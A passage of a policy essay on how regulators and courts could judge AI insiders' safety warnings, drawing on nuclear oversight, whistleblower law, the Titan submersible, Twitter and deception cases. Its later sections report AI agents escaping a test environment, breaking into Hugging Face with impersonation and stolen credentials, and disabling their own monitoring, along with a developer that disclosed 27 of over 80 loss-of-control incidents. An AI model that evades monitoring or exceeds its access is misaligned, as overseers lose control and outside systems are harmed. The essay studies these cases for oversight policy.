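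Inspectors returned in December 2024 to review what the company had done. They came back in March 2025, interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and examined two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture. They found no new safety culture issues. The NRC obtained corrective action and checked it twice without establishing that the company had broken a rule.

It is harder to say whether the fear has gone. NRC tables show that allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Workers may have regained confidence in their managers, or they may have stopped reporting to the NRC as well. Either could explain the drop, so the March 2025 interviews are better evidence of improvement, though they took place only months after the original finding became public.

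The finding does not seem to have done the company lasting regulatory harm. The NRC concluded that Saint Lucie operated safely throughout 2025 and kept it under normal oversight, with every inspection finding graded green. The plant's two units can now operate until 2056 and 2063, according to the local radio station WQCS (*NRC approves extended licenses for St. Lucie nuclear plant units*, 2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Tampa Bay Times that the NRC discourages inspectors from escalating their findings, which has produced "grade inflation" and made green ratings less meaningful.

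In an earlier case at the same company, investigators were able to prove retaliation, and the binding rule meant the company had to pay a fine. In 2017 a contract worker reported a concern about rules for wearing radiation monitors during refuelling and lost the job the same day. According to the Miami Herald, the NRC concluded that the dismissal was wrongful and that a vice president had created a fake journal to justify it.

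The NRC can also turn its expectation about the work environment into a requirement for a single plant. In October 1996 it ordered Millstone's owner to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to bring in an independent third party to oversee it. No general regulation required either step, but refusing them would have violated the order.

### Access and powers in reserve

A promise is useful to an investigator only if the investigator can obtain its text and find out what the company did. Nuclear companies submit their regulatory commitments to the NRC in writing, so the agency has the wording. Its inspectors can examine procedures and work records at the plant, and at Saint Lucie, resident inspectors work on site full time (NRC, 2025). The FAA similarly holds the manual describing a manufacturer's approved quality system, and it can inspect the factory.

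Saint Lucie shows why access to people matters too. The 12 interviews in other departments alone would have given a reassuring picture of the plant. The allegations led inspectors to operations, where they needed dozens of interviews to find out how widespread the fear was. An NRC staff paper estimates that changes to reactor oversight would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The agency would then depend more on insiders to tell it where to look, but would have less time to check what they report.

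Companies also know that the NRC can require more than its regulations do. The agency normally presumes that a plant that complies with them is safe enough, but it can go further if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or a substantially greater potential for a known one. A company that ignored a Notice of Deviation about cracking joints could therefore face an order, even if no regulation had required it to inspect them.

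This power limits how far nuclear practice counts against the third premise. The NRC has substantiated claims using its own non-binding expectations or a company's promise. It has also persuaded companies to act on such claims, but always as the agency that controls their licences. Its record cannot show whether a company would respond the same way to an authority that could only ask for an explanation.

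## Reports of danger where no rule was broken

US employment law includes a danger test, which covers a report of a serious hazard even when the hazard breaches no regulation or company promise. An inspector looking for a breach compares events with a written requirement, such as the test interval in a reactor's licence, but an official applying a danger test has no such requirement to check and must weigh how much harm could follow, how likely it is and how soon it might come.

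The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees from retaliation for disclosing information that they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of a law, rule or regulation. It also covers evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Because these are alternatives, an employee who reports a danger does not have to name a rule that was broken.

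### How courts decide what is dangerous enough

The Federal Circuit explained how to apply the phrase in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) and in an earlier ruling in the same dispute. Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional aide that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. Her superiors put her on leave three days after the newspaper published its article, and dismissed her the following July. She had complained that underfunding had become dangerous, but had not accused anyone of breaking a law.

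The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first decided that the law did not protect her remarks because they raised a policy disagreement on which reasonable people might differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, ruled that the board had wrongly applied a standard from cases about gross mismanagement. A report of danger can qualify for protection even if it is also one side of a policy dispute.

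The court told the board to consider how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious its consequences would be. Likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, and severity helps determine whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify, and harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.

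When the case returned in 2010, the court applied these factors to individual statements. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because she had identified a serious harm that was already happening and given its cause. It held that the law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, which was part of the same complaint but did not describe a danger.

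In a third, vaguer remark, Chambers said there were no longer enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces. The board's two members disagreed about whether the remark was specific enough, and the court did not need to decide.

The court also reviewed earlier successful claims. A designer of body armour had warned that the mines soldiers faced were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. Armour built to that specification would still have left soldiers in grave danger, so a test that looked only for a breach would have missed the problem. Another employee had coughed up blood because of his agency's sandblasting practices. An employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons had objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without suitable education or experience. Her detailed account of the risks was enough for the board to hear her case, but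 not yet enough for her to win it. The court summarized the successful claims as involving either harm that had already occurred or detailed circumstances that made harm likely.

### Protecting the speaker does not stop the hazard

Employees must show that a disinterested observer, knowing the facts they knew or could easily find out, could reasonably conclude that the danger exists. An employee can therefore be mistaken about a hazard and still keep the law's protection. Chambers's expertise in public safety helped her show that her conclusion was reasonable.

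The judges threw out the charge based on the parkway remark and told the board to reconsider whether the remaining charges justified dismissal. They, too, had no power to address the hazard by ordering the Park Police to put two more officers on the parkway.

An insider allegation program would need to use the factors differently, because its staff would have to decide for themselves whether the harm was likely, imminent and serious, using records that the employee might never have seen. A ruling that an engineer reasonably feared a disaster does not substantiate the claim that a disaster is likely. Even if the staff found that it was likely, the authority could not act on that finding unless another law let it order a correction.

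### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal Act does not cover the staff of private AI developers, but a bill before Congress would protect them under a similar test. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines an "AI violation" to include violations of federal law connected with AI. The term also covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI, if the danger is "substantial and specific" and threatens national security or the public's health or safety.

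LawAI, a legal research group, considers the bill's most important feature to be that it would protect people who cannot point to any violation of law by their employer. The National Whistleblower Center makes a similar point, which addresses the complaint AI employees made in their 2024 open letter. The bill separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

AIWI and CARMA (2026), two organisations that study AI whistleblowing and AI risk, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" because they add an undefined hurdle. The test for federal employees does not include these words. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model can switch off its own monitoring, and tells a regulator on Tuesday. The danger may be substantial and specific, but the employer could argue that it has not yet had time to respond. If the company adds a second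 monitor on Wednesday, the engineer may have to show that this was not enough. Without a safety rule, the company's own safety framework might be the only written guide to what counts as an appropriate response.

The bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose". If the bill passes, a court could read that wording to cover less certain harms than the judges in Chambers's case accepted.

Senators introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1792, and it was still in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

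Even if the bill became law, it would mainly protect the person who reports. According to PolicySoup, it would bar retaliation against employees and contractors who report internally or to regulators, the Department of Justice or Congress. The term "AI violation" determines which reports qualify. The bill would not make it an offence for a developer to leave a danger unaddressed. California's SB 53, already in force, also has a danger provision.

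### The Titan submersible

An insider gave a detailed warning about the Titan submersible more than five years before its implosion killed five people. OceanGate, a private company in Washington state, used Titan for dives to the wreck of the Titanic. 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* identifies David Lochridge as the company's director of marine operations. According to the radio station WCMY, he submitted a report in January 2018 that described imperfections in the vessel's carbon-fibre hull, among other concerns. He said OceanGate fired him days later, and he filed a complaint with OSHA, the workplace safety agency.

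OceanGate never had its submersible Titan certified by a classification society, an independent body that checks vessels against published engineering standards. Titan imploded in June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic.

Lochridge was not a federal employee, but his report would probably have done well on the factors in Chambers's case. A hull failure at great depth would kill everyone on board, engineers could examine the physical flaws he described, and the company intended to take people down. His later testimony that it was "inevitable something was going to happen" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025) is weaker evidence than the 2018 report, because he gave it at a 2024 hearing, when everyone knew the outcome. The hull that imploded was also a replacement for the one he had criticised, which OceanGate retired after finding a crack in it.

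The Coast Guard published the findings of its highest-level investigation into the Titan submersible in August 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The board's chair, Jason Neubauer, called the deaths preventable. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection among the main causes. The board also found "glaring disparities" between the company's safety protocols and its practice, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. Investigators could therefore judge OceanGate by its own safety documents, but they did so only after the deaths.

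The authorities may not have acted on Lochridge's warning because no applicable rule gave them a basis for doing so. The board's recommendations, which include expanding federal requirements for submersibles and closing gaps in international maritime policy, lend this some support. They would make little sense if the existing rules had been adequate.

The other explanation is that the agencies handled the complaint badly. The Maritime Executive reports that the board faulted OSHA for failing to follow up properly. The board thought that better communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard might have brought OceanGate into regulatory compliance or led it to abandon the Titanic dives. Compliance requires rules to comply with, so the board evidently believed that some rules applied to Titan.

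The evidence favours poor handling as the main explanation, though slowness was probably not the main problem. OSHA closed the retaliation case in late 2018, after Lochridge and OceanGate settled their lawsuits and more than four years before the fatal dive. OSHA says it referred his safety allegations to the Coast Guard. But the settlement did not make the hull safer, and the referral evidently did not lead to a proper investigation of it. OSHA and the FAA divide responsibilities in a similar way in aviation. This division can work only if the technical agency takes responsibility for the safety claim and somebody checks that it has done so.

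Titan is therefore poor evidence that investigators need a binding rule to judge a claim. They could have inspected the hull and asked engineers whether it was fit to carry people. It is less certain that the Coast Guard could then have stopped the dives. The board said only that better coordination "might" have changed the outcome.

### David Robinson's warning about OpenAI

David Robinson's complaint is much harder to judge. On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Few people would have been better placed to allege a breach of the framework, but his central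 complaint was broader.

Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that this "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as systems become more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and use layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

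In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he presents his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, not as wrongdoers. According to Сизов's *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, he also thought the debate should go beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture.

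A court is unlikely to apply a danger test to the essay, because Robinson resigned from a private company and published in a magazine, which is not one of the channels PolicySoup lists in its summary of the AI bill. But the test's factors still help show which of his claims an authority could investigate. As in Chambers's case, the claims are best considered separately.

His most specific claim was about a delayed shutdown. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that OpenAI strengthened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that its defences soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm without shutting the model down, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. The claim is strong on likelihood and timing because the failure had already happened. Severity is harder to assess.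 Chambers could point to road accidents, but a late shutdown is dangerous only if the model could have done serious damage before it was stopped. An investigator would need to know which systems the model could reach and what it was trying to do.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. The employee who complained about unqualified safety managers at the nuclear-weapons transport agency raised a similar concern, but could describe in detail the risks of the work and the training it required. Robinson would have to show that the missing experience made a particular AI accident more likely, and even people who accept his general point might struggle to say which accident.

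The claim that trial and error guarantees failures is strong on likelihood. The Hugging Face break-in is one example, and more failures seem likely if OpenAI keeps working this way. But a "failure" could be anything from an embarrassing bug to an attack on a hospital. Until someone specifies the harm, an official cannot say how severe it would be or when to expect it. The claim is closer to Chambers's remark about green spaces, which divided the board, than to her remark about the parkway.

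The most serious claim fits the test least well. Robinson cited a warning by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano saw a serious risk that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. The predicted harm is extreme and close, but its likelihood is hard to establish because the warning does not describe a detailed chain of events that an investigator could check. Under the court's reading, extreme severity helps to make a danger substantial but does not make it specific.

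The test may seem to get the priorities backwards by favouring a report of a certain rise in traffic accidents over a report of a modest chance of catastrophe, which could matter far more. But the court did not assign fixed weights to the factors or say that its list was complete, so a future judge could accept a lower likelihood when the stakes are very high. That judge would still have to distinguish a credible warning from a merely frightening one, and specific evidence is the most obvious way to do it.

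OpenAI's response also bears on likelihood. The company said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security and improving its live monitoring. Constantin notes that in the week the essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence that a safeguard can work at OpenAI under commercial pressure, but it does not explain why staff took two and a half hours to act on an alarm.

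Robinson's complaint about culture would probably fail the danger test by itself, but an authority could still look into it by interviewing OpenAI's staff, as the NRC did with operators at Saint Lucie. Investigators could ask whether launch schedules leave staff time to plan for failures, and how often managers delay a launch when staff say no.

### When experts disagree about the danger

A sceptic could argue that a danger test is useless for judging insiders' claims because experts disagree deeply about the dangers of advanced AI. Engineers can load a sample of carbon fibre until it breaks, but no similar experiment will show whether a future model will escape human control. Two qualified assessors could study the same records from OpenAI and reach estimates of the danger that are a hundredfold apart. An authority that adopted either estimate would be taking a side in a scientific dispute,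 and the company would have good grounds to challenge the decision.

The objection is sound for predictions like Christiano's. The ruling in Chambers's case does not resolve it, because the court held only that disagreement over policy does not remove a speaker's protection. The court did not explain how to determine which side is right about the hazard.

However, an authority can send an inspector before it settles the dispute. It could use the danger test to decide whether a report is specific and serious enough to justify an inspection. Workplace law already takes this approach. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, workers can request an inspection if they believe an imminent danger exists, even if they do not allege a breach of a safety standard. OSHA must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds for that belief.

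In the case of the alarm at OpenAI, an inspector using this approach could find out when the alarm sounded, who saw it, why it did not stop the run automatically, what the model could reach, and whether the company had since fixed the fault. Experts can agree on facts such as the times in a log even if they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. If the records matched Robinson's account, the authority could substantiate that part of it without ruling on the prediction of catastrophe, which it could not settle.

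If the test were used this way with too low a threshold, any worried employee could trigger an inspection of a company's most sensitive systems. Asking for specific facts, as the court did, would screen out weak reports, but also some sound warnings from people who can see that an organisation is becoming careless and cannot yet say what will go wrong.

The authority would also need a legal right to enter a company's premises and examine its records. The NRC and FAA have that right over the companies they license or approve, but a law that only protects employees from retaliation does not create it.

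An inspection can also leave the most important question unanswered. Suppose the inspector confirms the delay of two and a half hours. If the model is still running and can reach a hospital's computers, almost any expert would call the situation dangerous, and the lack of a rule would hardly matter. If the run ended months ago and did no damage, someone still has to decide how long a delay is acceptable. The case for requiring a binding rule is stronger here, although a company's own promise could also provide a standard. If OpenAI had promised to halt any run within ten minutes of such an alarm, the inspector could check the delay against that limit.

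## Published safety claims judged as true or false

Once a company publishes a safety promise, investigators can judge the company on whether the promise was true. US law forbids companies from deceiving the public, even about safeguards that no law requires. If OpenAI had told its customers that it halts any training run within ten minutes of an alarm, and an engineer showed that staff usually take more than two hours, a consumer-protection authority might be able to act on the false statement without having to decide what delay is safe.

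The company could then stop its runs faster or drop the claim that it does. Deception law permits either, which is the main difference between judging a company by its published claims and holding it to a safety rule.

### What an authority has to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. California's Unfair Competition Law is similar. The state's Attorney General must show that a practice was likely to deceive members of the public, but does not have to find a customer who relied on it and lost money.

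Materiality could be an obstacle when the claim is about how a company develops its models. Someone choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it gives good answers and keeps conversations private, but may not care how well the company isolates its internal test environment. A bank or hospital buying the same product might well ask about that.

To prove securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Shareholders who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their losses. The law is stricter about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can recover money from the company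 even if the mistake was honest.

### Praise, opinions and plans

Many published safety claims are too vague to prove false. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders complained that a health insurer had praised its own integrity and compliance while its Medicare business was breaking the rules. A federal appeals court held that such generic statements, which lawyers call puffery, could not mislead a reasonable investor. A court would very likely treat "we take safety extremely seriously" the same way.

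A statement of opinion is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company did not believe it, or left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If OpenAI announced that it had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, that would be mostly an opinion. An investigator would have to show that the people responsible did not believe it, or that nobody had run the tests they claimed to rely on.

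A statement of intention is false if the company never meant to carry it out. If a developer sincerely promises to monitor every training run and drops the plan a year later, it has broken its promise but did not lie when making it. Anthropic's roadmap of non-binding safety goals would be especially difficult to challenge as false.

Descriptions of current practice are the easiest claims to check. SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into US government agencies, had described its access controls and password rules in a statement on its website. The SEC sued for fraud. In 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the case, including claims about the company's general praise for its own security, but let the claim about the website statement proceed. In messages and presentations, employees had described practices well short of those in the statement. The SEC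 dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

### What an insider adds

Outsiders often see only a company's safety claim and the accident. If AI agents escape from a test environment, outsiders can tell that the safeguards failed, but not whether the company was lying when it called them strong, because it may have discovered the weakness at the same time as everyone else. An insider may have evidence of what the company knew, such as test results from three months earlier or a message in which a manager refused to pay for a second barrier.

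In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, Google+, and executives were warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that the risks it had described earlier had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo, and shareholders sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the main claims proceed, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

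In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that it disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that its product was safe. The state can make that argument without an expert consensus on the danger, but it needs the warnings, their dates and proof of who read them.

The SEC already runs a program for reports of misleading statements. It accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, and pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. But the tip has to concern a possible violation of securities law. An AI engineer worried about a model would have to show that the company had told investors something untrue about it, so some serious worries would not qualify.

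### Peiter Zatko's disclosures about Twitter

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security in late 2020 and dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice, and the Washington Post and CNN reported them in August. He alleged that more than half of Twitter's roughly 500,000 servers ran outdated or otherwise noncompliant software, that thousands of employees had poorly tracked access to core systems, and that executives had misled the board and regulators about these problems. Twitter called his account a false narrative and said it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership.

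The FTC could judge these claims against a 2011 order that was more precise than the general ban on deception. The order, part of a settlement after hackers broke into Twitter in 2009, barred the company for 20 years from misleading users about how it protected their private information. It also required Twitter to maintain a comprehensive security program and have an outside assessor examine the program every two years for a decade. Zatko alleged that the company had never complied.

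The order also allowed the FTC to seek fines if Twitter breached it. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million because it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then used them to target advertisements. The penalty shows that the order could be enforced, but it did not result from Zatko's disclosures, which came two months later.

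The result of his own report is much less clear. The FTC investigated Twitter's compliance, and in November 2023 a judge rejected a request by the company, by then owned by Elon Musk and renamed X, to end or loosen the FTC's order. Neither the FTC nor the SEC is known to have penalised the company for the failings Zatko described. Musk was the quickest to use the disclosures, adding them to his legal case for abandoning the purchase of Twitter, but he completed the deal at the original price before any trial.

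Zatko's case is good evidence that an insider's report can be judged against a company's statements, but it doesn't offer much evidence that doing so leads to action. He had been the executive responsible for security, and Twitter was already under an FTC order. It is difficult to say more because Musk took over three months after the disclosures, many of the security staff left, and the systems Zatko had described were soon under different management.

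### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, in San Francisco Superior Court.

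Much of the California Attorney General's case concerns whether OpenAI's safety practices matched its public claims. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to stop models from breaking out. It says OpenAI left out or removed protections when it experimented with its models, used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

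The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. This could support a claim of deception if OpenAI publicly described those policies as its practice, but a company that breaks a private rule has not necessarily misled anyone. The policies could also be evidence of what OpenAI considered adequate when it decided to go ahead.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges more than fraud. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists false or misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's models among the alleged frauds. The state also alleges that the agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other organisations' systems was fraudulent. The alleged unfair practice is that OpenAI developed highly capable models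 without safeguards to match the risk.

The public-nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that California law treats conduct as a public nuisance when it interferes with rights that a whole community, or many of its members, hold in common. According to Vinyas, the state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger people and businesses with internet-connected devices. A judge considering this claim will have to assess danger, as an official applying a danger test would.

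This may be why California included it. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Vinyas notes that most of those suits use the incidents with escaped agents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims. The attack harmed Hugging Face regardless of whether it had bought anything from OpenAI or believed the company's statements.

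According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This could have misled people if OpenAI implied that the 27 were a complete list, but the two figures may be consistent if it called them examples or counted only the more serious cases. OpenAI may not have had to report the others, because SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents.

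The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But the court could count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court counted individual misleading communications, such as brochures, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

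The court orders may therefore matter more than the fines, but Vinyas considers California's request for them somewhat vague. Some of the other states asked for more specific measures, from disclosing incidents to halting development of new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

OpenAI objects that California is singling it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

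This reply is more useful against the claims of unfairness and nuisance. If no developer can yet contain its agents reliably, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, and its repairs may reduce the need for a court order. But the reply does not address whether OpenAI's assurances before July were true. A company that knows its whole industry has a problem has more reason not to tell the public that it has solved it.

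### SB 53 and insiders' evidence in the complaint

California does not appear to have sued under SB 53, although that statute also bans certain false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither the complaint's caption nor Vinyas's list of alleged violations mentions SB 53. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute, so it might still invoke SB 53 later. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the statute after the break-in.

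The state found grounds to sue OpenAI over safety without relying on a rule written for AI, which is useful evidence for assessing the argument against insider programs. The state has not yet won, and a judge could still decide that OpenAI's assurances were puffery or that its testing was not a nuisance.

Insiders seem to have contributed little to the case so far. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk that AI progress will soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. That prediction, like Paul Christiano's, cannot show what OpenAI knew in July about its test environment.

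The state's more specific points come largely from OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The count of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told Bonta's office.

According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas only with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described some incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's description is accurate, the state lacks internal records of what staff knew before the attack and whom they told. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and an employee with relevant internal emails could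 do more to prove that than outside experts could.

### Anthropic's risk report and securities filing

An outside reviewer with access to internal data can sometimes do part of an insider's work. In a November 2026 review, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

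METR could compare Anthropic's account with the evidence without a safety rule. But an understatement of the rate of research progress is not necessarily deceptive, because the rate is an estimate on which competent people can differ, and METR's assessment described the situation in October, two months after the report. To show that the August report was misleading when Anthropic published it, an investigator would want to know what the company's own measurements showed that month and whether the people who wrote the report had seen them.

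Outsiders would struggle to check the report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves the public dependent on METR's word. An employee who had seen the August figures could tell an authority whether the redacted material supported the report.

Anthropic has since made related claims in a document with greater legal consequences, an amended registration statement it filed with the SEC on November 10. Anthropic said there that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

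That explanation combines an opinion about the future with a claim about the company's reasons. An engineer might have a memo showing that Anthropic's leaders had already concluded from tests of current models that the threshold was met. Investors could then argue that the explanation was misleading, provided the difference was important enough to affect their decisions. METR's estimate alone does not show that the threshold was met, because faster improvement on well-specified tasks may not be the kind of progress the threshold refers to.

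Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves, since an investor who has read about a danger cannot easily claim to have been surprised by it. Congress gave companies extra protection for predictions accompanied by meaningful warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. Since the Google+ case, a company that describes an accident as a possibility should also make sure that one has not already happened.

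### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

A cautious lawyer could read the *Cigna* and SolarWinds rulings and advise an AI developer to keep its praise general and remove the details. Saying nothing is often safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that the part of Rule 10b-5 covering misleading statements does not let investors sue over a pure omission, meaning one that does not make anything else the company said misleading. If developers followed this advice, insiders would have fewer published claims to compare with what they see at work, and the public would learn less about safety.

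The recent lawsuits seem to give developers a reason to follow it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they quote the companies' leaders at length. Their complaint includes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. California similarly used OpenAI's published research against the company.

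But these groups accept the companies' warnings as true, writing that the defendants "are not wrong", and use them to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and keep building them. A company could face that argument even if everything it had published was true. Deception law by itself gives companies a reason to be frank about risks, because a customer who has read an accurate warning is harder to mislead. It makes reassurance riskier, but the public would lose nothing of value if OpenAI stopped saying that its test environments were secure when they were not.

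The objection is stronger for specific reassurances that are true. A developer that halts training within ten minutes of an alarm might decide not to say so, in case staff one day take fifteen minutes. That would hurt investigators, because a number is far more useful to them than a general expression of concern. Business customers may limit the harm by demanding details before they sign a contract.

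After Bonta announced his investigation, OpenAI published both of the findings he cites, including one that agents could disable its monitoring. Its behavior so far does not fit the prediction that companies will publish less. However, the lawsuit is less than three weeks old, and its effect on what developers publish may not be visible until they next revise their safety frameworks.

A legislature can also prevent companies from staying silent by requiring them to publish certain information. Securities law, for example, requires registration statements to describe the main risks of buying the shares. Anthropic could not offer shares to the public without such a description.

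## Laws that require AI developers to follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage their most serious risks and to do what they have published. A company that breaks a safety promise may therefore now be breaking the law. Half of the fourth premise in the argument against insider programs is that frameworks are voluntary, and SB 53 undercuts that claim for these companies.

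Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside group will test every new model before staff use it extensively inside the company, and an engineer discovers that the company skipped a test. In 2025 the engineer could have shown only that the company had broken a promise. Since January 2026 the engineer may also be able to show that it broke a state law, which can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

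### What SB 53 requires

Under the central duty of California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an entry in a database of AI laws). This applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

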